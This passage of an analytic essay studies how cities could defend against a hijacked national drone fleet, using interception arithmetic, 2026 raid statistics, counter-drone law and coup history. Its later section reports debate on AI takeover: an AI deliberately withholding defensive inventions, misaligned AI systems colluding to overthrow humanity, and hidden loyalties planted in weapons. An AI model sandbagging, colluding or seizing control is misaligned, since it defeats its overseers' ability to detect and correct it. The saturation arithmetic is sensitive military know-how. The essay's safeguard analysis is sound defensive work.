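The formulas treat each shot as independent, but fog or a software fault can spoil many shots on the same night. Suppose each shot's chance of a kill is 0.85 on two nights out of three and 0.4 on the third, which still averages 0.7. With two shots at each of 1,000 drones, about 23 get through on a good night and 360 on a bad one.

The first formula also assumes that crews never fire at the same drone twice. If crews fired each of the 600 interceptors at a random drone, some drones would draw several shots and others none, and the defenders would stop about 343 drones instead of 420. Software that assigns targets prevents this waste, but a city that disconnects its crews from the military's network because it no longer trusts it may have to accept some wasted shots.

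A layered defense does better than either formula suggests. Suppose jammers stop 30 percent of the 1,000 drones before the interceptors launch, leaving 700. The interceptors stop 420 of those, and guns stop 20 percent of the remaining 280, or 56. The other 224 get through, compared with 580 when interceptors work alone. Pettyjohn similarly told The Cipher Brief that longer-range weapons have to thin out a swarm before short-range microwaves can deal with the rest.

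If the jammers, interceptors and guns all rely on the same list of friendly drones, and 1,000 attacking drones are on that list, all of them get through.

Decoys help the attacker. Of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones Russia launched in December 2025, 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). In the model, 600 armed drones facing 600 interceptors would land 180. Adding 400 decoys that crews could not tell from armed drones would raise the number of armed drones that land to about 348. A redirected fleet might have few decoys, but crews could similarly waste shots on loyal units' drones.

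### Concentration

A country can have plenty of interceptors and still lose the site that matters. Suppose it spreads 10,000 interceptors over 200 sites, 50 at each. An attacker with 1,000 drones is outnumbered ten to one overall. If the attacker sent five drones to each site, almost none would get through. If it sent all 1,000 to one site, the 50 interceptors there would stop 35 drones and the other 965 would get through, while 9,950 interceptors stayed on the ground elsewhere.

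The defenders could protect fewer sites. If they put 1,000 interceptors at each of ten sites, 300 of the 1,000 drones would get through, and if they put 2,000 at each of five sites, 90 would. But the remaining sites would have no interceptors, and the attacker could attack one of those.

Neighboring sites could also help each other. An interceptor flying at 250 km/h covers 20 kilometers in just under five minutes, so it might barely reach the next site within the six minutes of warning that radar gives against small drones. Ten sites would have 500 interceptors between them and could stop 350 drones. They would need to share a radar picture and launch within the first minute, which is difficult if they can't trust the network they share.

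Ukraine has concentrated large drone attacks on Moscow. In mid-November 2026, Russia's Defense Ministry reported shooting down 1,336 drones in one night. Moscow's mayor said about 600 drones were launched toward the city and that defenders shot down 191 on the approach and most of the others much farther away, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). In an August raid, some 600 drones also headed for Moscow, and defenders destroyed a third of them over the surrounding region, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war* (2026).

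Distance helped Moscow in both raids, because drones from Ukraine have to cross hundreds of kilometers of defended territory. A redirected fleet might take off from a base on the edge of the capital. Only the defenses nearest the target would then have a chance to fire, and whoever controlled the fleet would probably know how many interceptors those defenses had.

### The largest raids so far

Ukraine's Air Force reports how many drones Russia launches and how many Ukrainian defenses shoot down or jam. The March figures below come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026), and the May figures from Militarnyi's *Russia Launches Over 1,400 Drones Against Ukraine in One Day*. The October and December figures come from two reports by the Ukrainian outlet Центр журналистских расследований, *РФ ночью запустила две ракеты и 580 дронов, ПВО обезвредила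 536 БпЛА* (2026) and *ПВО обезвредила 117 из 127 российских дронов, есть попадание на шести локациях* (2026), respectively. ABC News reported the November figures.

| Raid in 2026 | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | 948 | 906 | 42 | 96% |
| May 13–14 | 1,428 | 1,362 | 66 | 95% |
| October 14–15 | 580 | 536 | 44 | 92% |
| November 15–16 | 158 | 131 | 27 | 83% |
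| December 5–6 | 127 | 117 | 10 | 92% |

Numbers alone did not overwhelm Ukraine's defenses. The May raid was the largest, yet Ukraine's result against it was nearly its best. Its worst result came against a raid of only 158 drones, almost half of which were jets. Ukraine stopped 71 percent of the jets that night and 94 percent of the other drones.

The pace of the May raid probably explains much of its result. Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push* reports that the drones came in waves and attacked places as far apart as Kyiv and the Hungarian border. Spread over 24 hours, 1,428 drones average about one a minute for the whole country, whereas a battalion's 300 drones could reach a single building within a few minutes. Ukraine's record is good evidence that a prepared country can handle more than a thousand mostly slow drones in a day, but not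 that it could handle a thousand over one district at once.

The results fit the model reasonably well. If each shot has a 0.7 chance of a kill, stopping 95 percent of drones takes two or three shots at each. Stopping 77 percent, the share of jet drones that Ukraine shot down in one week of late November, takes little more than one shot at each. By Vivdych's account, 255 jet drones and roughly 70 other drones escaped that week. The comparison with the model is loose because jammers stopped some of the drones without anyone firing.

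Ukraine has an interest in making its defenses look effective, and some other figures are less flattering. *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the hit rate of Russian drones in October 2025 at close to 20 percent and linked it to Russia's strategy of saturation. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, an anonymous tally (Owl Insight, 2026), found that Ukraine downed about 82 percent of the 6,421 drones Russia launched in November 2026.

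Drone speed seems to have hurt the defense more than drone numbers did in 2026. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported that the share of drones intercepted fell from 90.1 percent in June to 86.8 percent in July, even though Russia launched fewer drones. The foundation mainly blamed faster models and estimated that the drop led to 160 additional hits on infrastructure.

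A high stop rate can also hide a lot of damage. The October raid left more than 600,000 Ukrainians without power, according to h.ua's *Масована нічна атака РФ 15 жовтня* (2026), although Ukraine had stopped 92 percent of the drones. (Russia also fired two missiles.)

Russian figures are less useful because they can't be used to calculate a stop rate. The Defense Ministry reports only the drones it intercepted, as Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026) points out. The most it has reported intercepting in one night is 1,441, on November 16–17, according to Коммерсантъ's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026).

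The Russian totals may also be too high. The ministry's August reports add up to about 18,200 drones, or 587 a day. Late that month, Zelenskyy said Ukraine was launching just over 300 long-range drones a day on average (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Zelensky calls for Ukraine to launch 1,000 drones at Russia daily*). Russia may be counting shorter-range drones as well, or exaggerating.

Iran's attacks on US bases and Gulf states in 2026 are harder to compare with the model. The Washington Post's tally of damage at US sites leaves out how many drones Iran launched and how many the defenders shot down, so it can't be used to calculate the share of drones stopped.

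One conflict can drain the defenses available for another. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell to 17 percent in April, from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung suggested that heavy American use of interceptor missiles during the war with Iran might have contributed. *Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, 2024) also warns that long-range air defenses could run short of missiles in a sustained fight against swarms. A government whose fleet turned on it during a foreign war, or soon after one, might start with few interceptors left.

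Most countries are less prepared than Ukraine. The Cipher Brief reported that in July 2025, Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, told NATO officers he knew of no member country that could defend its cities against 200 to 300 Shaheds a day.

### Getting the fleet into the air

In the examples so far, every attacking drone is assumed to be ready to fly. But most of a 200,000-drone fleet would be in storage, and people would have to unpack the drones, charge the batteries, attach the warheads and set up the launchers.

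Suppose preparing a drone takes one person 15 minutes. Fifty people could prepare a battalion's 300 drones in an hour and a half. A thousand people would need about half a day to prepare 50,000 drones and two days to prepare 200,000. Charging could take longer. With 500 chargers and an hour per battery, 50,000 drones would take more than four days.

Somebody also has to drive most of the short-range drones to where they will attack. At 200 drones a truck, moving 50,000 would take 250 truckloads, and loyal police could stop trucks at a roadblock. But a driver might not know what was in a sealed container, so a plotter would not need to win over every driver.

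Short flights also limit how many drones can be in the air at once. That number is the launch rate multiplied by the flight time. If a site launches one drone every ten seconds and each flies for nine minutes, it can keep only 54 in the air, however many it has in storage. An attacker would need 19 such sites to keep 1,000 in the air. Racks that launch many drones together would remove this limit. Intel flew 2,066 drones in one light show in 2018, according to Bell, although those drones carried no warheads.

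Each worker might also warn outsiders or refuse to take part. In the earlier example, a plot with 20 operators had an 82 percent chance of staying secret. Adding 100 ground workers lowers that to 30 percent.

These figures cover only the last steps before an attack. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* projected that 330,000 people would be developing, building and operating Russia's drones by 2026. The estimate is rough and includes factory workers, who could not stop an attack with drones already in storage but could keep the fleet from replacing its losses.

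Kallenborn and Plichta describe attacks on storage sites as a way to stop drones before launch, but warn that intelligence agencies can rarely locate every drone. Loyal forces would have an advantage over a foreign enemy here, because a state has records of where it keeps its own drones. They might not even have to fire, since they could block a gate, cut the power to the chargers or park vehicles across a launch area. But they would have to reach the base in time, and its guards might be taking orders from whoever redirected the fleet.

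### Whether robots could take over the work

Software will probably replace pilots before robots replace ground crews. The Cipher Brief reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has said the United States could deploy swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre expected a broader shift to swarm warfare over the next several decades, and the interview's summary describes physical warfare as "bound by logistics." AI has advanced quickly since then, but better planning software doesn't remove the need to physically move supplies.

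Some of this work is already easy to automate. Commercial docking stations can charge and launch small camera drones with nobody nearby, and warehouse robots can move crates. Attaching live warheads and repairing damaged drones are harder, because the work varies and a mistake could blow up the building.

Partial automation could still make a plot much easier. If robots did 90 percent of the work of preparing 200,000 drones, 100 people could finish in two days what would otherwise take 1,000 people. The remaining jobs would give those 100 people a lot of power to stop the attack if they understood what they were preparing.

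A plotter might not need robots to replace ground crews. Operation Spiderweb relied heavily on human direction, but it didn't need a crew beside each container at launch because people had loaded the drones in advance. If a military keeps armed drones in ready-to-launch containers, its soldiers have already loaded them under lawful orders, when they had no reason to refuse.

The number of drones that are charged, armed and near a city matters more than the total in storage. A government could keep that number low by storing warheads in a separate building and requiring different people to release them. This would slow the military's response to a surprise attack, but probably few foreign threats require drones with a nine-mile range to take off from a base outside Washington within minutes.

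### The three test cases

In this example, a defense holds if no more than ten drones get through, roughly the number Operation Spiderweb used for each aircraft it destroyed. The table covers the same city as before, whose 50 crews have time for 200 shots, but now with a kill chance of 0.7. In the last column, software launches all 500 interceptors and spreads them evenly among the attackers, without waiting to see which shots hit.

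| Drones arriving together | Get through against 50 crews | Get through if all 500 interceptors launch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | Almost none |
| 300 | 160 | 48 |
| 500 | 360 | 150 |
| 2,000 | 1,860 | 1,650 |

The crews can hold off about 100 drones arriving together, but only about 70 at the 50 percent hit rate in the earlier example.

A battalion's 300 drones would therefore break through if they arrived together, because the city's crews wouldn't have time to check each shot before firing again. If they did have time, and could take up to three shots at each drone, they would need 417 interceptors, which the city has, and only about eight drones would get through. If the battalion had only enough people or launchers to send 50 drones at a time, with several minutes between groups, the city would probably hold.

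One service could defeat this city with 1 percent of its 50,000 drones. If those 500 were ready nearby, at least 150 would get through even if the city launched every interceptor. A government could buy 100,000 interceptors, enough for two shots at every drone in the service's fleet, for about $250 million, but spreading them over 200 sites would leave only 500 at each. The country as a whole might hold, because loading the remaining 49,500 drones would take long enough for the other three services to reach some of the bases.

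Interceptors could not stop the national fleet of 200,000 drones. Even with one interceptor for every drone, 60,000 would get through, and most of the military's own interceptors might never launch. If only 1 percent of the fleet were ready near the capital, the city would face 2,000 drones and could stop at most 350.

The fleet's need for ground crews would then matter more than the city's weapons. If one ground worker in ten refused to prepare drones and nobody replaced them, 20,000 drones would stay in storage. Shooting down that many would take more than 28,000 interceptors, and all of them would have to be in the right places.

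## Defenses held outside the redirected chain of command

If someone redirected the whole national fleet, many of the interceptors in the right places would belong to the same military, and their crews might have orders not to launch. Someone outside that chain of command would have to hold a defense, whether another armed service, the police, a city, an ally, a company or the public. None of them could match 200,000 drones, but they might protect a few important places long enough for soldiers, courts and the public to react.

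### Who could hold an independent defense

A defense held by a separate service is independent only if its holders also have their own source of warning, their own supplies, and legal permission that the fleet's commander can't withdraw. A police unit with 50 interceptors still depends on the air force if it waits for the air force's radar data, and on the drones' supplier if its interceptors run the same software as the drones.

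| Holder | Why it might stay independent | What could undo that |
|---|---|---|
| Another armed service | It has its own officers, crews and heavy weapons | The head of state usually commands it too |
| Police | In many countries they answer to local officials | They have little equipment, and national law may limit its use |
| City governments | Voters elect them separately, and they control streets and rooftops | They have no air defense crews |
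| Allies | They are outside the country's chain of command | Firing over a foreign capital could look like an invasion |
| Companies | They have money and sites of their own to protect | They need government licenses and contracts |
| Citizens | There are too many of them to order to stand down | They have no radar and may not legally use most weapons |

Another military service could help most if only one service's drones were hostile, and least if the head of state had redirected every service's drones. The US National Guard might be an alternative, since governors normally command it in their states, but the president can call it into federal service, and much of its equipment comes from the federal government.

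Allied crews could help within minutes in a small country that already hosts foreign air defense units. The United States hosts almost none. Even allied crews already present would have to decide whose request to accept if two people claimed to be the lawful leader. Allies might find it easier to cut off spare parts or satellite services. Citizens can mostly provide warnings and passive protection, such as nets and prepared basements.

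### Buterin's case for local defense

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for local defense against an AI takeover. He is responding to a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In the scenario's worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

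Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings. His countermeasures rest on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, including defense against drones, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
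2. Consensus-1 can't hack the defenses of every other country or city and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way. Some police forces are local and others have a strong national command, and governments could either buy everything from one company or combine local and open-source technology. He admits he is more hopeful about the second than most security experts are. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws at first, but developers with similar tools could eventually remove the flaws from critical software before releasing it. For the third, he wants more varied media and personal AI systems that check claims for their users.

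Even if the defenders couldn't win outright, a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Buterin also prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves," because a powerful AI could take over a central defense and attack with it, so by his standard a city should buy nets before interceptors.

Buterin's essay deals more with pandemics, hacking and persuasion than with drones, and he calls its arguments speculative. But the preconditions apply to a redirected fleet with little change. The first two concern who controls the defenses. The third affects whether crews will fire, because a crew that believes the drones are on a lawful mission won't treat them as targets.

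### Would a stronger AI allow it?

In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agrees that local defenses could prevent an instant and total victory but doubts they could win the war that followed. France might protect its power grid from hacking and still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

He also doubts that anyone would be left to build the defenses. He expects the leading AI companies to absorb or crush their competitors, so that no trustworthy AI of similar ability remains. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that AI would design the defenses in this scenario, and that the best AIs would all belong to one coalition. If a particular device could stop them, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Even hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would train their systems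 in similar ways on similar data.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, replied that an AI would risk exposure by holding back. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could publicly fund many worthwhile projects while neglecting the few that would work against it, and that people would never agree on what the omission meant. Davidson still thought the test could help, but conceded that a company probably wouldn't make the effort to run it.

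Davidson was also less worried about a rival AI six months behind, because new physical infrastructure takes years to build. He saw this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into one project.

Lukas Finnveden, another co-author of the Forethought report, came closest to addressing a redirected fleet when he said he doubted that all the AI-run police forces in the United States together could compete with an AI-run national military. He thought it more plausible to divide the military itself among AI systems from different companies. But those systems might all be misaligned, and might agree to overthrow humanity and share what they gained. Davidson asked why none of them would instead make a deal with humans and expose the rest. Finnveden favored offering such deals but doubted that humans would offer enough.

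Demski's objection is strong against defenses nobody has invented yet, but hardly applies to a steel net or a machine gun. A city could buy simple equipment now and refuse later software updates. That would protect it only for a while, since many of Ukraine's interceptors became too slow within months of Russia's switch to jet drones.

Kokotajlo's distinction between surviving the first strike and winning the war matters less against a human plotter. An AI that controls the factories can wait, but a coup may fail if it doesn't succeed quickly. Davidson explains why in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, citing the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters win by convincing soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. Davidson thinks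 that 10 percent of an AI-run force could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing.

If a city's defenders visibly fought back for a day, that would contradict the announcement, even if most of the drones got through. The effect on undecided officers could matter more than the number of drones shot down.

### Dividing control of the fleet

A local defense also has a better chance if no one person can send the whole fleet against it. Forethought suggests two ways to divide control. Different groups of autonomous weapons could report to different officers, so a general who wanted to use them all would have to persuade each officer. Or a large group could operate together, but several people would have to approve its orders, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones.

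The first method requires very small groups. The city in the earlier examples could hold off about 100 drones arriving together. Limiting each officer to 100 drones in a fleet of 200,000 would take 2,000 officers. That may be impractical in a war, but a government could apply the limit to drones stored within range of the capital.

The second method depends on how many approvals the system requires. Suppose a plotter has a 30 percent chance of winning over any one official, and each official has a 95 percent chance of approving a legitimate order in time. If they decide independently, the results are:

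| Approvals required | Plotter gets the order approved | Legitimate order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 95% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 77% |

Requiring four of five officials to approve an order is better in both respects than relying on one. Requiring all five would block almost a quarter of legitimate orders, which no military would accept. But the advantage depends on the officials being independent. If the head of state appointed all five and could replace them overnight, the real odds might be close to those for a single official.

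Forethought also wants militaries to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single disloyal supplier could provide enough weapons for a coup. The suppliers would need to use AI from different developers too, because a single developer could plant a hidden loyalty in all the weapons. But defenders would then have to prepare for more kinds of drone.

Another proposal is a remote off-switch that humans control and that works even if the weapon's AI disobeys. If a court or parliament held one, it could ground thousands of drones from outside the chain of command without shooting them down. A military would reasonably worry that an enemy might steal the codes. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

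A leader preparing a coup could try to remove all these safeguards. Forethought answers that some, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, can't be changed without another party's consent. It also argues that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. Dividing control of the defenses would stop opportunists better than a leader with years to replace the people in the way.

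### Who may legally stop a drone

American law makes it hard for anyone to prepare a defense without federal permission. Section 333 of the Communications Act bans deliberate interference with any licensed radio station or any station the US government operates, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Another federal law prohibits destroying aircraft in flight, according to Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026). Even detecting a drone by intercepting its signals may violate wiretapping laws.

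Until recently, only the military and a few other federal agencies had exemptions. Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments theirs in 2018. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies (Congressional Research Service, *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, ruled that trained officers acting under the new law could use jammers without violating section 333 (*Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*). The police powers expire at the end of 2031 (FCC, 2026).

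The roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States could in principle supply thousands of defenders outside the military, but the federal government controls nearly every step of their counter-drone work, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. Only the FBI can certify officers to stop drones. Agencies may use only federally approved kinds of equipment and normally have to give 30 days' notice of an operation. They have to tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a system, or as soon as practical. An officer certified only to detect drones and warn their operators may not stop one, even in an emergency.

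Some sites can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year, so a power station could have a permanent defense. For now, training is the tighter limit. By July 1, 2026, the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies at a center on Redstone Arsenal, an Army post in Alabama. The city in the earlier example had 50 interceptor crews. Keeping one certified officer in each crew around the clock would take 210 officers working 40-hour weeks, more than three times as many as the FBI had trained nationwide.

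The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). It wants the Attorney General to allow training elsewhere, with the FBI still setting the curriculum. More sites would increase the number of trained officers, but those officers would still depend on the FBI.

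Before stopping a drone, an officer must decide whether it poses a credible threat, and a military drone diving on a city hall could plausibly meet that test. The officer's immunity for jamming it would be less certain. The FCC based that immunity on federal supervision of the police. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, argues that such immunity protects only agents of the federal government, whereas the new rules treat local police as acting independently. If CTIA is right, police have a weaker legal right to jam a redirected fleet because they act independently of the federal government, which is also why they would be useful against it.

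A president who had redirected the fleet might also try to suspend the officers' certifications. A police chief under attack would probably ignore the suspension, and a court might later excuse that decision. But the agency would still lack the equipment and training if it had never received permission to acquire them.

American companies and private citizens have no comparable powers, but in August 2026 France's parliament allowed approved operators of critical infrastructure, and their contractors, to detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated sites, according to Defense News' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). Across Europe, it is often still unclear who may order a drone shot down and who is liable if it hurts someone when it falls. The French state decides which operators to approve, so a future government could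 presumably favor friendly ones.

Ukraine has more experience with armed companies, but keeps them under military direction. Nearly 100 had joined its private air defense program by October 2026, and their crews fight under Air Force commands, according to Mukhina's *To scale up air defense without straining the front, Ukraine enlists business* (2026). But when the program had 51 companies, only four had crews on combat duty, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's private air defense has quadrupled since spring*.

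Space War reports that participating companies must also connect to software that shows commanders which teams are shooting at which targets. This helps prevent crews from hitting friendly aircraft or all firing at the same drone. It would also let anyone who took over the Air Force's command see which companies were resisting. Still, the crews hold the weapons, so they could disobey an order to stand down more easily than an unarmed company could improvise a defense.

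### How rival forces have behaved

Rulers have long kept armed forces outside the regular military to protect themselves from coups, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), Erica De Bruin drew on 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries, and found that coups against such rulers are less likely to succeed. The extra forces worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, not by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. This fits Singh's view that a coup depends on everyone expecting it to succeed.

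Counterbalancing didn't reduce the number of coup attempts, however, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, covers 110 countries over fifty years. It finds that few coup attempts become civil wars, but that the risk rises when the military has an armed rival, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

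These findings apply best to a general or a single service that redirects its own drones. They apply poorly to a head of state who redirects drones, because the forces De Bruin studied include presidential guards and militarized police, which often exist to protect that leader. A local police force or a parliament's own guards would be a better counterweight to a president, but her results don't show how effective they would be. Her mechanism also depends on soldiers who can change their minds, so it could still sway drone operators and ground crews but not the drones themselves.

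In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, mutinied and sent columns toward Moscow. Its crews deliberately shot down several Russian military helicopters and an Il-22M command plane, killing at least ten airmen. The Patriot and Kuwaiti cases involved mistaken identity, but Wagner's crews were in open conflict with the military whose aircraft they hit. The mutiny shows that soldiers may fire on their own side when their leaders tell them it has become the enemy.

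Wagner is otherwise a discouraging model. The Russian state had paid for and armed the group, which then used its air defenses to protect a march on the capital. Wagner fired at a few large crewed aircraft, which are much easier to detect than hundreds of small drones. Most of the regular army neither joined the mutiny nor resisted it much. Prigozhin called it off within about a day, so it is unknown whether Wagner could have kept its air defenses supplied without the state.

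Sudan's divided military protected neither its ruler nor the public. Omar al-Bashir, then the country's ruler, built up the Rapid Support Forces from Darfur militias, partly as protection against his own army. The two forces removed him in 2019 and took power from the civilians in the transitional government in 2021. In April 2023 they went to war with each other after failing to agree on how to merge. Both sides have used drones, and the fighting has driven more than 10 million people from their homes.

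The Rapid Support Forces were a full army, with their own commander, income and foreign support. A police unit with interceptors on a rooftop couldn't fight the kind of war they fought. The comparison would be closer if every governor or mayor built up thousands of armed interceptors and began using them in political disputes.

In Myanmar, people with no state behind them have fought a military equipped with drones and jets. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups adapted commercial drones to drop explosives. In October 2023, an alliance of ethnic armies used large numbers of these drones in an offensive that overran many army posts. The junta then bought more drones and jammers, and by 2025 it had taken away much of the resistance's advantage and recaptured several towns.

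Myanmar's resistance suggests that civilians can build a useful drone force in a couple of years, but that a state with money and foreign suppliers can catch up. Its fighters had remote territory, porous borders and allies who had fought the army for decades. People in a capital would have none of these advantages, and perhaps only a few hours to prepare. The resistance was also better at attacking army posts with drones than at protecting villages from air attack, and people facing a redirected fleet would urgently need that kind of protection.

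These histories support using counterweights that can protect a place but not capture one. A radar, a net and interceptors that ram drones near a parliament give their owners little power over anyone else. Training existing police may also provoke less resentment in the military than founding a new armed service, although De Bruin's research doesn't test that directly.

### The trouble with widely held jammers

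Jammers are probably the worst defense to hand out widely, because they affect people who have nothing to do with the drone. Even a 1-watt jammer can drown out GPS signals 10 kilometers away, which is about the cruising altitude of an airliner. The airliner's body partly shields the antenna on its roof, and pilots have other ways to navigate, but a plane approaching an airport would be much closer to a jammer on the ground below.

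Rare mistakes also add up. If 1,000 police agencies each had a jammer and caused one serious case of interference every 20 years, the country would have about one a week. Because a redirected fleet might never attack, the public would see the harm long before any benefit, and would probably demand that the police give up the jammers.

CTIA wants the FCC to begin with a closely monitored trial, and to make police notify affected license holders or get their approval before deploying a jammer. That requirement is sensible for a football game but too slow for an attack that arrives in nine minutes. A standing agreement for a few fixed sites, with frequencies and power limits settled in advance, could reduce the conflict between protecting license holders and responding in time.

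In November 2026 five federal departments, led by a White House task force, agreed on a common process to evaluate counter-drone equipment and keep it from interfering with aircraft (Newsroom America, 2026, *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace*). The agreement followed a surge in unauthorized drone flights over sensitive sites (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). A single process should make flying safer, but it also gives the White House more influence over which defenses everyone else can use.

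Criminals would also want jammers. Smugglers already use drones to fly drugs, weapons and phones into prisons, and they could use a stolen jammer to ground a police drone that was following them or block an officer's radio. A city could reduce the risk by keeping its jammers in a store that two officials from different offices must unlock together. This might delay the jammers' use by several minutes, so the city would still need nets in place and interceptor crews on duty to stop the first wave of drones.
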